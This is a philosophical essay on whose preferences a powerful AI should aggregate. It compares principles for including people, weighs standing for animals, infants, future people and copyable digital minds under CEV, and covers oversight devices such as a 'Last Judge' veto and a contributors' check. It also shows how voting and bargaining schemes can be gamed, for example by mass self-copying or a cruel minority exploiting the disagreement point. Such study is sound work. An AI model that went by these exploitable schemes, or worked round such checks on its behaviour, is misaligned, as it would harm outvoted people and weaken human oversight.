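Goodin also argued that including too many people does no harm, since those with no interest in a question would vote at random and cancel each other out. Lagerspetz imagines 1,000 people with something at stake and a million without. He doubts that the million would vote at random, because people often vote from prejudice or from a wish to control how their neighbours live. Even if they did, their votes wouldn't cancel out well enough. With a million coin-flip votes, the gap between the two sides has a standard deviation of 1,000 votes. If all 1,000 people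 with a stake agreed, the random votes would overrule them about one time in six. If they split 600 to 400, the random votes would reverse their decision about 42% of the time.

The practicality objection is weaker for an AI, because a system that learns or extrapolates values could in principle count everyone each time without holding an election. CEV would do something close to this for people now alive. The worry about swamping small groups remains, because the system would still need a way to determine whose preferences to set aside on a question that matters only to a few.

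### The people who must obey

The all-subjected principle gives a say to the people subject to a decision. Its supporters define "subject" differently, and *Is the All-Subjected Principle Extensionally Adequate?* (Andrić 2020) collects their definitions. In 1989 Dahl wrote that every adult subject to a government and its laws has a right to belong to its electorate. Ludvig Beckman counts anyone whom a legal rule binds, and Arash Abizadeh counts everyone subject to the exercise of political power. Andrić divides such views into those that give a person a claim because the law binds her and those that give her one because the state can coerce her.

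The case for the principle again starts from self-government. Anyone the law can punish should help make it. Olympe de Gouges made this argument during the French Revolution, when she said that women who could go to the scaffold should also be able to enter the legislature.

The principle looks narrower than Goodin's, but it seems to include tourists as well as resident foreigners. It can also include people abroad, because states often write laws for people who never visit. Goodin notes, for example, that states have long claimed the right to prosecute anyone who counterfeits their currency, wherever it happens. Andrić replies that a state that makes laws for foreigners does owe them a say in those laws, but that it can avoid the obligation by not making such laws. A state could not avoid the obligation this way under the possibly-affected version, which also counts the laws a state could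 make.

Andrić rejects the all-subjected principle for a different reason. He imagines a country called Bureaucracia with detailed traffic laws, and a neighbour, Lazyland, that instead of writing its own passes one law giving Bureaucracia's rules force on its roads. Bureaucracia now wants to add a speed limit. The limit will also bind the Lazylanders, who strongly oppose it, so the principle implies they should have a vote. Most people would say they shouldn't, because they chose to copy Bureaucracia and can stop. A defender of the principle could reply that only Lazyland's own law binds them, but Andrić considers this and still thinks the principle fails.

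A government that hands its welfare decisions to a foreign company's AI model is doing something similar to copying Bureaucracia's laws. The citizens must live with the results, but their complaint is mainly against their own government. The company is more involved than Bureaucracia, though, because it sold the model for that purpose, while Bureaucracia never asked anyone to copy its laws.

Most AI systems don't give binding orders, so the all-subjected principle gives little basis for including people whose lives these systems change in other ways. But everyone alive would be subject to a superintelligence that nobody could disobey, so the principle would then include roughly the same people as CEV.

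### Power in proportion to stakes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010), in *Democracy and Proportionality*, propose that "power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes." A person's stake is how much the available options differ in their effect on her interests. Those interests include her broader flourishing, not just her finances, and strong feelings alone do not entitle her to more power.

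Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that equal power fails to treat people with equal respect when some have much more to lose, because it leaves those people under the control of others who barely care about the outcome. Power in proportion to people's stakes also gives them more control over their own lives, since each person alone decides matters that concern only her. Equal votes remain appropriate where stakes are roughly equal, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey think they are in national elections.

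Their last argument is a theorem. Let Iᵢ(x) measure how well option x serves person i's interests, and let f be a function that makes the same gain count for more when it goes to someone worse off. In a choice between x and y, person i's vote has weight |f(Iᵢ(x)) − f(Iᵢ(y))|. If everyone votes for the option that serves them better, the weighted majority always picks the option with the higher total of f(Iᵢ) across everyone. Because the rule ranks every option by a single total, it can't produce the cycles that can occur under ordinary majority voting.

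Suppose an AI translation tool would raise two users from 100 to 105 on some scale of well-being and lower a translator from 9 to 4. An ordinary majority vote would adopt the tool by two votes to one. Suppose instead that each vote is weighted by the size of the change in f(well-being) for that voter. If f(x) = x, each vote has a weight of 5 and the tool wins by 10 to 5. If f is the square root, the users' votes weigh about 0.25 each and the translator's weighs 1, so she blocks it. The choice of f decides the outcome here, so whoever picks f has a lot of power.

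Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept that measuring stakes requires a theory of justice. Arrhenius suspects that a measure of stakes designed for other purposes would give power to the wrong people. For example, someone might be so disgusted by a neighbour's reading habits that his well-being suffers, but that shouldn't give him any control over what the neighbour reads.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that someone who could measure stakes precisely would still need a vote to find the best decision, because knowing how much a decision matters to people doesn't reveal which option they want. A designer may know that a change to automatic captions matters greatly to deaf users without knowing whether they want it. This is a good argument for voting, but it is weaker for an AI that extrapolates people's wishes, because the AI would also estimate which option they want. The weighted vote would then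 only add up welfare, and the people concerned would have no independent check on the total.

### Four people and one AI system

The principles lead to different conclusions about who should have a say when a company decides how a widely sold AI system will behave.

| Person | Actually affected | Possibly affected | Subject to the decision | In proportion to stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A translator who never uses the system but whose job it changes | Yes | Yes | No, unless the law makes her follow its output | A large say |
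| A citizen of a country without AI firms | Yes, if the system makes a real difference there | Yes | Usually not | Anything from none to a large say |
| A person not yet born | Disputed | Disputed | Not yet | A share held by trustees |
| A developer with a large financial stake | Yes | Yes | Only as a citizen under AI laws | Some, but less than her money suggests |

The main weakness of the all-subjected principle for AI is that it gives the translator and the foreign citizen no say in what the company builds, because they don't have to obey the company. Yet what it builds may change their lives more than most laws do. The translator can at least vote for a government that regulates the company, but the foreign citizen usually can't.

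Tännsjö (2007), in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, argues that major political decisions do not affect people in the distant future at all. Such decisions change who meets whom and when they have children, so within a few generations a different set of people exists. Someone born three centuries from now on a badly polluted Earth would not have been born under a cleaner policy. If her life is worth living, the pollution hasn't made her worse off. Tännsjö still thinks that polluting the Earth may be wrong, but not because it harms her, so she has no claim to a vote on those grounds.

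A powerful AI would presumably change who is born at least as much as any government policy. The argument doesn't cover a child already conceived when the company decides, and it depends on refusing to compare a person's life with never existing. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give absent people's share of power to trustees, and they suggest the whole electorate as the trustee for future generations.

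The developer is the hardest person to place under proportionality. Losing half of a very large fortune may do little to her flourishing, so her stake could be smaller than the translator's. Yet Brighouse and Fleurbaey cite shareholder voting, where power follows the number of shares, as an everyday example of their principle. They also note that older voting systems excluded people without property, partly on the ground that only taxpayers had a stake in politics. If designers used money as a proxy for stakes because it is easy to measure, proportionality would favour the wealthy people it was supposed to restrain.

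Of the four principles, proportionality probably gives the most sensible answers for ordinary AI products, though not precise ones. For a superintelligence, it also provides an argument that the coalition reading of CEV lacked. When everyone's survival and whole future are at stake, people's stakes are about as equal as they ever get, which justifies giving every member equal weight without appealing to who could obstruct the project.

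*Defining the demos* rejects the premise that having interests at stake entitles someone to a say. It argues that democracy concerns people acting together, and that not everyone with interests can act. Instead of widening the vote, it proposes limits on what a group may do to others. Those limits would protect the translator and the unborn person without giving them a say. Somebody would still have to set the limits, so the boundary problem returns unless people who disagree about a great deal can agree on them.

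### Alignment with whom?

Gabriel thinks people with different moral beliefs can agree on principles for AI. He argues that even someone who had discovered the true moral theory couldn't expect to convince everyone else through evidence and reasoning, so building it into a powerful AI would mean imposing it on others. So he looks for principles that people could endorse for different reasons, which the philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus. His leading candidate is human rights. Some people support them because they hold life sacred, others because they see a contract between citizen and state, and others because rights tend to reduce suffering.

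He doesn't think each society's own principles of justice would be enough. Some societies accept oppressive practices, decent societies can still clash, and a global technology may be hard to divide along national borders. But he also sees problems with relying on rights. Nearly everyone accepts rights against violence, but these leave most of an AI's choices open. Rights to goods such as health care would guide it further, though fewer people support them. No widely accepted right protects the translator's particular job, for example.

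Gabriel also considers looking for agreement among existing codes of AI ethics. He cites a review by Jobin and colleagues of 84 documents, which found convergence on transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. Private industry had written the largest share, and Africa, South and Central America, and Central Asia had contributed few. So a "global" consensus may have formed without anyone from countries that lack AI firms. Gabriel concludes that talk of a consensus may be premature.

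Another of Rawls's devices, the veil of ignorance, asks people to choose principles without knowing who they will turn out to be. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, suggests that a large language model might approach the same impartiality by the opposite method. Rawls removed people's identities, while a model absorbs the writing of many kinds of people and has no class or nationality of its own. Neuman notes that developers select the texts, and that human raters and company policy shape the model afterwards. A person behind the veil also needs to know who she might turn out to be, and a model's list of possible people would barely include those who left little writing.

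*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* treats alignment as a relationship among four parties: the assistant, its user, its developer and society. An assistant is misaligned if it disproportionately favours one of them at another's expense. This improves on a model with only a user and a machine because it includes the translator and the foreign citizen as part of society. It also counts the developer's interests without letting the developer profit by manipulating users. However, it treats society as one party, though society is made up of billions of people who disagree. Judging what is disproportionate also requires a standard, which would have to be something like Brighouse and Fleurbaey's stakes.

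Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would replace the summing of preferences with standards that the relevant stakeholders negotiate and agree on. Each AI system would follow standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant. In a sum, many small gains for users can outweigh the translator's loss. If the standards need her agreement, the users' side has to offer her terms she can accept, perhaps retraining or a slower rollout. The stakeholders can also vary with the role, so a school's tutoring system doesn't need the consent of the whole world.

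The word "relevant" doesn't solve the boundary problem, since any of the four principles could be used to define it. Real negotiations also favour whoever can most easily walk away, and here that is more likely to be the company than the translator. Designers could instead ask what everyone would agree to under fair conditions, as in Jürgen Habermas's test, under which a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in rational discussion. Such a test can cover people who aren't born yet, because they don't have to take part. But as Lagerspetz points out, it gives nobody an actual right to agree or refuse. The translator would have to rely on the designers' estimate of what she would have accepted.

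## Animals, infants, future people and digital minds

The translator could tell the designers that they had guessed wrong about what she would accept, but a hen, a six-month-old baby or someone born in 2150 can't. All three may be moral patients, beings whose interests matter for their own sake, and a powerful AI could change their lives more than it changes hers. CEV gives standing to the baby but not to the other two. Moret argues in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* that CEV should include all three.

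He calls his alternative Sentientist CEV. The machine would do what all sentient beings (those that can have good or bad experiences) would agree they want after long reflection in better conditions. These beings include farmed animals, wild animals and any digital minds (minds that run on computers) that turn out to have feelings.

### The case for including everything that can suffer

Moret begins with versions of CEV that extrapolate the values of only men, or only the chief executive of the laboratory that builds the machine. Under men-only CEV, women would count only as far as men cared about them on reflection. Moret thinks this would be unacceptable even if men might come to care about women's interests as much as their own, because there is a real chance that they wouldn't, and women would then be harmed. Animals face the same risk under ordinary CEV.

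Moret thinks the risk is greater for animals. People tend to care most about those who are close and similar to them, and almost any human is closer and more similar to other humans than a chicken is. Humans also already keep farmed animals in factory farms and kill nearly all of them before adulthood, for small gains in taste. If men had treated women this way, anyone who knew about it would expect worse from a men-only CEV, so Moret lowers his expectations of a humans-only CEV accordingly.

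Moret worries about s-risks, events that would cause vastly more suffering than Earth has ever seen. People who like nature might spread wildlife to other planets, along with the suffering that fills many wild animals' lives. The AI might run internal programs that feel pain, since pain seems to have evolved because it helps steer behaviour. It might also simulate history or ecosystems in such detail that the simulated creatures have feelings. Some people might create suffering minds for fun.

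Humans are harder to hurt on as large a scale as digital minds or wild animals. Digital minds are easy to copy, and wild animals keep reproducing without anyone's help, whereas suffering humans would fight back or stop having children. Humans can also report that they are in pain.

His argument comes down to four premises:

- Designers have strong reason not to expose excluded moral patients to serious harm if a better option is available.
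- A humans-only CEV exposes non-humans to such harm, and is more likely to harm them than men-only CEV is to harm women.
- The harm could be so vast that even a small chance of it matters a great deal.
- Giving non-humans standing would make it much less likely.

Someone who reads CEV as a coalition could reject the comparison with women because women can obstruct a project in ways that hens can't. But that reader has trouble explaining why babies get a vote. The claim that humans might neglect other minds seems sound, and Yudkowsky gives an example. He imagines most people voting for a rule that lets anyone with computing power do anything with it, including creating innocent minds and torturing them. The rule harms none of the voters, so it passes despite objections from people who care about fairness.

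The last premise is the weakest because it depends on how much weight each being gets. Moret would include anything with a non-negligible chance of being sentient, which may well cover insects. There are at least a quadrillion ants, or more than 100,000 for each human. He gives no rule for weighting different beings, and if each ant counted as much as a human, humans would have almost no say.

### Extrapolating a squirrel

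Moret thinks a machine that could extrapolate human volitions could probably do the same for simpler minds, since every sentient being at least wants good experiences and wants to avoid bad ones. The machine would model a squirrel's mind, give the model more knowledge and better reasoning, and see what the model preferred, without changing the squirrel itself. Moret admits that nobody knows what such a model would want. He doesn't think a squirrel's inability to reflect on its values is a reason to exclude it, because humans can't work out their own extrapolated volitions either.

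That reply works only in part. Fred from the remote island could in principle study for years and come to agree with the wish that the machine attributed to him. No amount of explanation would bring a squirrel to agree, so by Yudkowsky's measure its extrapolated volition is always at long distance, where his original rules weaken a "yes" much more than a "no". Its volition could therefore have a fair amount of influence in stopping the machine from hurting it, but very little in deciding what the machine builds. That may be about right, and it would also limit the influence of the ants, though Yudkowsky later made those rules optional.

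Another worry is that a machine that served the wishes of predators, such as foxes, might help them hunt. Moret answers that the prey's wishes would count too, and that the wish to escape intense suffering is probably the strongest any being can have.

He concedes three practical doubts. First, narrowly failing to implement Sentientist CEV could be worse than aiming at something less ambitious. If the machine valued digital minds and created huge numbers of them, but failed to notice when they suffered, it would cause the disaster the scheme was meant to prevent. Second, someone could accidentally reverse a sign, so that the machine maximised the opposite of what every sentient being wants. Third, if other decision-makers strongly preferred ordinary CEV, pushing to include animals might provoke a backlash that left the animals worse off. He therefore concludes only that there are strong reasons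 for Sentientist CEV, not that anyone should try to build it.

### Why Arbital leaves mammals out

Arbital has three replies to people who want CEV to include all mammals. One is that if people would decide after enough thought that mammals deserve protection, or even a vote, their extrapolated volitions will provide it. If they wouldn't, Arbital takes this as evidence that including mammals was wrong, and building them in from the start could make that mistake permanent.

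*Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) describes an argument that might produce such a correction. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Some philosophers say the same of the human tendency to favour humans, which natural selection may have produced whether or not it is justified. Extrapolated humans would know this argument but might not accept it, since such arguments are very controversial. Even if they did, it wouldn't tell them how much a shrimp matters compared with a person.

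Both possible mistakes are also hard to undo. Mammals that start with votes can vote against their own removal. If they start without votes, only humans can let them in, and humans may gain from keeping them out. Someone who thinks a hen's pain is bad whatever humans conclude has no reason to accept Arbital's reply, which settles the matter only if what humans would want on reflection determines what is right.

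Arbital also warns that extrapolated animals might want terrible things, such as a world in which they rule as "God-Emperors" over other, suffering animals, and that they might outvote humans to get it. Moret's answer about prey works fairly well against this, since the suffering animals would have votes too, but he is guessing about minds that nobody has modelled.

The remaining reply is that people who care about animals can use their own influence to protect them. Arbital borrows this from Nick Bostrom's parliamentary model, in which each party has limited influence and can concentrate it on the decisions it cares about most. Few people would gain much from hurting animals once a superintelligence could give them nearly anything else, so a small, determined minority should be able to stop it. Arbital considers it fair that the minority uses up some of its influence this way, because the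 programmers have no particular reason to side with a vegan over someone who doesn't care about animals. But people won't use their influence to prevent suffering they haven't noticed, such as pain inside the machine's own programs.

Arbital acknowledges that the first two replies, taken alone, would also let a project's contributors extrapolate only themselves. The contributors could argue that they might be wrong to extrapolate all of humanity, and that if it is a good idea, their own extrapolated volitions can do it later. They could also argue that strangers' volitions might contain "some spectacular horror".

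Arbital would guard against such horrors with the contributors' final check on the result. It also discusses first trying a CEV that includes animals, subject to the same check. The only reason it gives against this is that animals play no part in the politics of building the machine, though it doesn't accept powerlessness as a reason to exclude babies. Moret adds that if including animals would change the machine's behaviour enough to be dangerous, then excluding them must change it too, so supporters of ordinary CEV can't also assume that animals will do equally well either way.

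### Infants

Babies have standing under CEV, but it isn't clear what the machine should extrapolate. Yudkowsky brings them up to explain why he wouldn't let each individual's volition govern that individual alone. A six-month-old has no wish to become an adult, and that plan exists in her genes and in her parents' minds. A machine that gave her more knowledge and faster thought, but added nothing from outside, might produce a super-infant, an enormously capable mind that never became what her parents would call a person. Yudkowsky has the same worry about people with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease, whose volitions might not include what others would call rescue.

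Yudkowsky doesn't think the answer is obvious. A distant civilisation might see nothing wrong with super-infants, or it might require every mind to reach some minimum maturity before going its own way, as a six-year-old has to grow up before making certain decisions. He would let the majority of extrapolated volitions decide, and he expects them to want babies to grow up. A baby would therefore be a member, but the other members would decide what kind of person the machine should take her to be.

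The machine can model how a baby's values would develop as she grows up, which it can't do for a squirrel, but the result depends on her upbringing. The same girl might become devout in one home and an atheist in another. If the machine models the upbringing her parents would give her, it nearly gives them an extra vote. If it considers many possible upbringings, her views on religion become too unpredictable to count for much. That leaves what she would want after almost any childhood, such as health, freedom and people who love her. Those wishes are probably enough to protect her, but they give her little influence over questions on which cultures disagree. Children under five make up about 8% of humanity, so the choice of method could change the outcome of a close decision.

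### People who don't exist yet

Tännsjö argued that a major decision changes who is born, so it can't make distant generations worse off than they would have been. A machine that takes orders from future people has the reverse problem, because it can choose whom it will take orders from. Yudkowsky noticed a related difficulty in 2004. CEV is supposed to anticipate choices that people will later regret, but its own output shapes those people, and he was still working out how to avoid an infinite loop.

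Moret shows how a simple rule could go badly wrong. Suppose the machine must maximize the average satisfaction of everyone who will exist after it acts. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) gives the existence of at least fourteen stars as an example of a wish that is trivially easy to satisfy. The machine could satisfy 90% of the wishes of 8 billion humans. Or it could satisfy only 10% of those wishes and create 8 trillion digital minds whose only wish is that at least fourteen stars exist. The second option raises average satisfaction to 99.9%, so the machine would choose it.

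Moret's own rule counts only the beings that exist when each decision is made, and adds new ones as they come into existence. The 8 billion humans would refuse to create the star-lovers because they would foresee what the star-lovers would do to them. If the machine did start something terrible, its victims' wish for it to stop would count as soon as they existed. Moret concludes that s-risks caused by the machine would become almost impossible.

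That seems too confident. The machine has to recognise the victims as sentient, and his own near-miss worry suggests it might not. Someone born in 2300 also gets no say until then, and her vote can't restore resources that earlier members have used up. A present majority could even make itself permanent by creating successors who share its views.

Evelyn, one of the rival claimants in the Arbital discussion, would give weight to the people who would have existed in future generations. If this means the people who would have been born without the AI, the AI can't change who is counted. But once the AI is running, most of those people will never be born. The scheme would still give them votes, while giving none to many of the people born instead.

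A designer might object that a merely possible person has no claim on anyone. Shulman and Bostrom discuss the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". Most people reject a strict reading of it, which would mean that nobody has a moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. On a milder view, there is strong reason not to create miserable lives but no duty to create happy ones. Possible people would then not need votes on whether to bring them into existence, but the scheme would need some way to prevent miserable lives.

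### Minds that can be copied

Software is easy to copy, so Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could outnumber humans within a fraction of a human lifetime. Equal votes would then give digital minds control of the government, including taxes and property law. *Ideas wanted*, an online request for suggestions, asked what should happen to "one person, one vote" if one person can be copied repeatedly.

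CEV has this problem even if it counts only humans, because a detailed computer copy of a human mind arguably is a human. Suppose a rich man makes a trillion copies of himself shortly before the machine starts, each with a slightly different memory so that no two are identical. If each mind gets one vote, the copies hold 99.2% of the votes and the 8 billion biological humans hold the rest. The copies will achieve little if each wants to rule the world personally, because they will all disagree, but if they all want a statue of the original man in every city, almost all the votes will favor it.

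Shulman and Bostrom suggest that someone who duplicates himself might have to share his voting power with the copies. If he made a trillion copies, each would have about a trillionth of a vote, so he couldn't gain influence by copying himself. This seems fair when the copies are new, but after 50 years of separate lives they may be as different as siblings, and even identical twins get a vote each. The rule also doesn't cover minds that aren't copies of anyone, so a company could still gain votes by designing a trillion different minds that all admire it.

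Brighouse and Fleurbaey would weight votes by what each voter has at stake. Suppose a decision would take 10 units of well-being from each of 8 billion humans and give 0.05 units to each of a trillion copies. The humans would win by 80 billion to 50 billion. If each copy gained 0.1 units instead, the copies would win by 100 billion to 80 billion. The copies win whenever each has more than 0.8% as much at stake as a human does, and they would easily have that much at stake in a decision about whether to delete them. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, giving them 120 months of life in total. If the minds also thought a thousand times faster than humans, they would experience 120,000 months.

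*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* distinguishes a crowd that outweighs humans by its numbers from a single mind that has more at stake than any human. Shulman and Bostrom call the single mind a super-beneficiary, which might, for example, feel pleasures as intense as the worst human pain. If votes are weighted by stakes, dividing votes among copies does not reduce such a mind's influence.

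| Rule | Share of votes held by the 8 billion humans | Who could exploit the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per mind | 0.8% | Anyone who can afford copies |
| One vote per original | Nearly all | Anyone who can design new minds from scratch |
| Votes in proportion to stakes | Under half once each copy has more than 0.8% of a human's stake | Anyone who can design minds with very strong interests |

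Limits on creating minds would help with all three. Shulman and Bostrom test such limits by asking whether people would accept them for humans. If anyone could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, societies would probably set quotas or require parents to put money aside first. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Bostrom and Shulman similarly warn against simply applying current human norms to such different minds.

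For CEV, the limits would have to apply before the machine starts. A cut-off date would exclude the rich man's copies, but also any children born after it. The most reasonable arrangement is probably for new copies to share a vote and gradually gain their own as their lives diverge, with a limit on how many minds anyone can create. Somebody would still have to decide how far copies must diverge to get separate votes.

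### Protection without a vote

Designers can protect ants or unborn people without giving them a vote. They can prevent members from overriding some interests, appoint proxies, or provide for membership to grow later.

Protected interests are fixed limits on what the machine may do to a being, whatever the members want. An example is a ban on creating any mind that is likely to suffer intensely. The ban doesn't depend on how many beings it protects, so it could cover a quadrillion ants without giving them control. It would also avoid Moret's near miss, because the machine wouldn't fill the world with minds whose pain it might overlook. But protected interests guarantee only a minimum, so a hen that nobody may torture can still spend her life in a bare shed. Someone must also write the list, and Yudkowsky refused to because he thought that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least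 three wrong. He guessed that humanity's extrapolated volition would add a bill of rights itself. Under his plan, animals would have protected interests only if humans chose to grant them.

Humans might need this kind of protection too. Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways to divide resources: all to humans, all to super-beneficiaries, or 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. The super-beneficiaries would lose almost nothing under the split, and humans might still find it at least 90% as good as having everything, because digital minds would make the world so much richer. The bargain would be hard to maintain once humans were a tiny minority, so they suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold it. They also ask whether it is right to engineer minds to consent, since many people would be uneasy about parents who used genetic engineering to give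 their children particular dispositions.

A proxy is a person or procedure that speaks for a being that can't speak for itself. Appointing one guarantees that someone will argue for the being, but not that the argument will be accurate. Parents usually know and love their babies, while a guardian for wild fish would be guessing. Moret's model of a squirrel is also a proxy, and its output would also be a guess. Proxies let designers set a group's influence independently of its size. For example, one guardian could cast 1% of the votes on behalf of all ants, though there is no obvious reason to choose 1%. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's idea of making the whole electorate the trustee for future generations seems weak, because people could vote for their own interests when acting as trustees too. An independent trustee would be better, though people alive now would still have to appoint it.

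Later extension means admitting other beings after the machine starts. If it is optional, as in Yudkowsky's plan for chimpanzees, the members may never admit them, and a chimpanzee that dies before the members decide gains nothing. Automatic extension is much stronger because it needs no one's permission. Teenagers get the vote when they reach a certain age, and Moret's rule would similarly admit every new sentient being. With digital minds, though, automatic extension would bring back the problem of the trillion copies unless something limited copying.

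Protected interests look like the best place to start for animals, because designers don't need to extrapolate a hen's preferences to be fairly sure that she doesn't want to be in agony. Future people need protected interests as well as automatic membership, because a vote in 2300 would have little effect if earlier members had already made the most important decisions.

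## How members can still be outvoted, harmed or removed

A person with standing has a vote, but other people's votes can still decide what happens to her. Yudkowsky raised this problem with his own proposal, CEV, in 2004. He imagined that after the machine extrapolates everyone's values, only 20% of humanity care about kindness and fairness, while the other 80% form a single selfish bloc. The 80% wouldn't vote for a universal hell, because they would have to live in it, but they might vote to rewrite the process so that it counted only themselves, or to have the 20% grow up selfish too. He called this "a real possibility" under CEV as he then understood it.

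Making the 20% selfish would be harder to detect than removing them, because they would all still have a vote. Yudkowsky's original rules would probably have let a determined 20% block either plan, but he later allowed a "sufficiently strong win" to rewrite the process, and a four-to-one majority may well count as one.

### Why Yudkowsky wrote no rights into the machine

Yudkowsky refused to include in the initial process a list of rights that no majority could override, even though such a list would seem to solve the problem. He expected to get some of the rights wrong. He also thought that every safeguard makes the design more complicated, and so more likely to contain an error, and that a safeguard might forbid something that would have turned out to make sense. In his view, programmers who adjust the process until it gives the answer they like are no longer asking humanity what it wants.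 Without their changes, CEV might have extrapolated far enough to reach a kinder humanity anyway.

Christian Rovner, who questioned Yudkowsky about the proposal, was uncomfortable that nothing in the design ruled out the 80% scenario. Yudkowsky replied that a machine can learn of an inalienable right only from people who believe in it. If most people don't believe in it even after reflection, he argued, enforcing it gives a minority's moral view power over everyone else. When he asked whether Rovner would want a minority to have that power over him, Rovner answered, "Not over me, but over themselves."

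This is a good answer because a right not to be removed doesn't let the 20% run anyone else's life. Yudkowsky objected that such a right amounts to giving individuals control of their own affairs from the start, which he had rejected because nobody could undo it later. He admitted that his design is wrong if libertarians are right about morality, and defended it only as the more cautious choice.

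But caution doesn't clearly favour Yudkowsky's side. If a majority disenfranchises a fifth of humanity, its victims can't undo that either. For them, at least, one right too many looks easier to live with than disenfranchisement. He even predicted that, for each right humanity did adopt, most people would later say the programmers should never have left it to a vote.

He offered an off switch instead. Programmers must not steer a running CEV, but they may refuse to go ahead at any point before the final launch. They could also leave the decision to a "Last Judge", someone chosen for tolerance. The judge would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. Arbital suggests putting this person in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that the programmers learn nothing more. The judge's task is hard because even a good future would probably horrify people today.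 A judge who vetoes anything shocking would also veto moral progress, but one who has learned to tolerate shocks might let the 80% through.

If the first design fails, Yudkowsky would allow the programmers about three tries in all. He counts this as 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of three). One replacement he mentions is an imaginary civilisation of people in the "99% niceness bracket". That scheme would prevent kind people from being outvoted, but it would give no real person standing.

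### A check by the people who built it

Arbital considers a harsher version, in which 90% of humanity are selfish and no better method of extrapolation would change that. This majority wants rights for itself and the freedom to create artificial people and hurt them. Its desire is so strong that it would win even if preferences were weighted by strength. The people who sponsor and build the machine all belong to the other 10%.

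In that case, Arbital argues, the builders lose each of their reasons for sharing control. Being fair to the 90% conflicts with being fair to the artificial people. The 90% never supported the project, so the builders wouldn't be betraying supporters. Nor can the builders defer to a wiser process if, by their own lights, it isn't wiser. Arbital therefore proposes three stages:

1. The machine extrapolates everyone on Earth, as though nobody were going to check the result.
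2. It extrapolates the project's contributors, weighted by how much each contributed. They can accept or reject the result, but they can't amend it.
3. If they reject it, the machine extrapolates everyone again, leaving out whatever in each person would act alone and without concern for others if it had unchecked power. The contributors vote on this fallback too, and a second rejection shuts the machine down.

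Two further rules are meant to prevent strategic voting. The machine deletes any worry about the check from people's extrapolated minds, so the threat of rejection can't shape what they want. It also deletes contributors' thoughts about whether they would do better under the fallback, so they judge only whether the result is too horrible to allow.

The check gives contributors a second vote. An uncontacted tribe has equal weight in the first vote and none in the second, while a funder who made most of the contribution might decide the second vote alone. This is a milder form of Carol's rule of weighting people by influence, because contributors can only refuse. But refusing twice returns the decision to the project team, who still know how to build the machine. The check also protects only what contributors care about. If the 90% wanted to hurt the Sentinelese and the contributors didn't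 find that too horrible, the plan would pass.

The fallback excludes people openly. In Arbital's scenario, it could remove most of the influence of about 7 billion people because of what they would do with unlimited power, rather than anything they have done. Arbital defends this as poetic justice, since people who think it fine to act unilaterally can't complain when others do the same to them. That answers their complaint, but it doesn't show that their wish to avoid pain should count for less than anyone else's. They would have to rely on the people who remain, who would at least have passed a test of concern for others and are probably not the worst people to rely on.

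A bigger difficulty is whom "others" includes. If it means only humans, a man who would respect every human being but keep artificial people as slaves does care about others. He and everyone like him would pass the test, and the fallback could then produce the result that the contributors had rejected. If "others" includes artificial people, it is hard to see why it shouldn't include animals, and then anyone who would still cage hens after long reflection might lose influence. So the programmers have to decide which beings matter before they can run the test. Whichever definition they choose, a man who sincerely believes that torture saves souls may pass, because he cares about other people's welfare.

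### How a cruel minority can win

The independent researcher Thomas Cederborg found that one method of weighting preferences by their strength gives the most power to the people who most want to hurt others. Such weighting was meant to protect minorities from majorities.

The method is the parliamentary model that Arbital relied on to protect animals. Bostrom (2009) designed it in *Moral uncertainty* for one person who is unsure which moral theory is right. He imagines a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. Someone who puts 90% on egoism and 10% on utilitarianism would live mostly for himself, but the utilitarian delegates could give way on other issues in return for a donation to research on preventing human extinction. To stop a majority from ignoring everyone else, Bostrom has the delegates bargain as if a lottery will settle the vote, with each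 option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes, though the option with the most votes always wins. Newberry and Ord (2021) developed a fuller version, based on the same kind of lottery, in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*.

In Arbital's version, the delegates represent people. Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, asks what happens if a tiny group of fanatics sincerely believes that everyone else deserves as much suffering as possible. Their delegates think they have some chance of winning the lottery, so they will vote for the maximum punishment unless someone offers them something better. The other delegates fear that chance, so they agree to vote for a lesser punishment, which can be almost arbitrarily bad as long as the machine can devise something far worse. Cederborg's example involves 10¹⁵ tortured minds for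 each heretic, but a reader pointed out in a comment that an example with five people, some cake and one sadist would show the same flaw.

The flaw lies in the disagreement point, bargaining theorists' term for what the parties get if they fail to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt explain in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (2019) that a deal must leave every party at least as well off as the disagreement point, and that a party that gains little from agreeing has a stronger position. Unlike in a real negotiation, there is no fact about what would happen if the delegates in an imaginary parliament walked away, so somebody has to choose a disagreement point. Bostrom's lottery amounts to choosing a "random dictator", which gives each delegate an equal chance of getting their way completely.

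Suppose 1% of people would create a hell worth −100 to each of the others, while the other 99% would create a world worth +1 to one another. The disagreement point for someone in the 99% is then:

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01

An outcome in which the 99% get no resources but suffer no harm is worth 0 to them. They gain 0.01 by accepting it, so the 1% can claim every resource in return for not creating the hell. This works only if the 1% really want the hell, because the delegates represent what people actually prefer.

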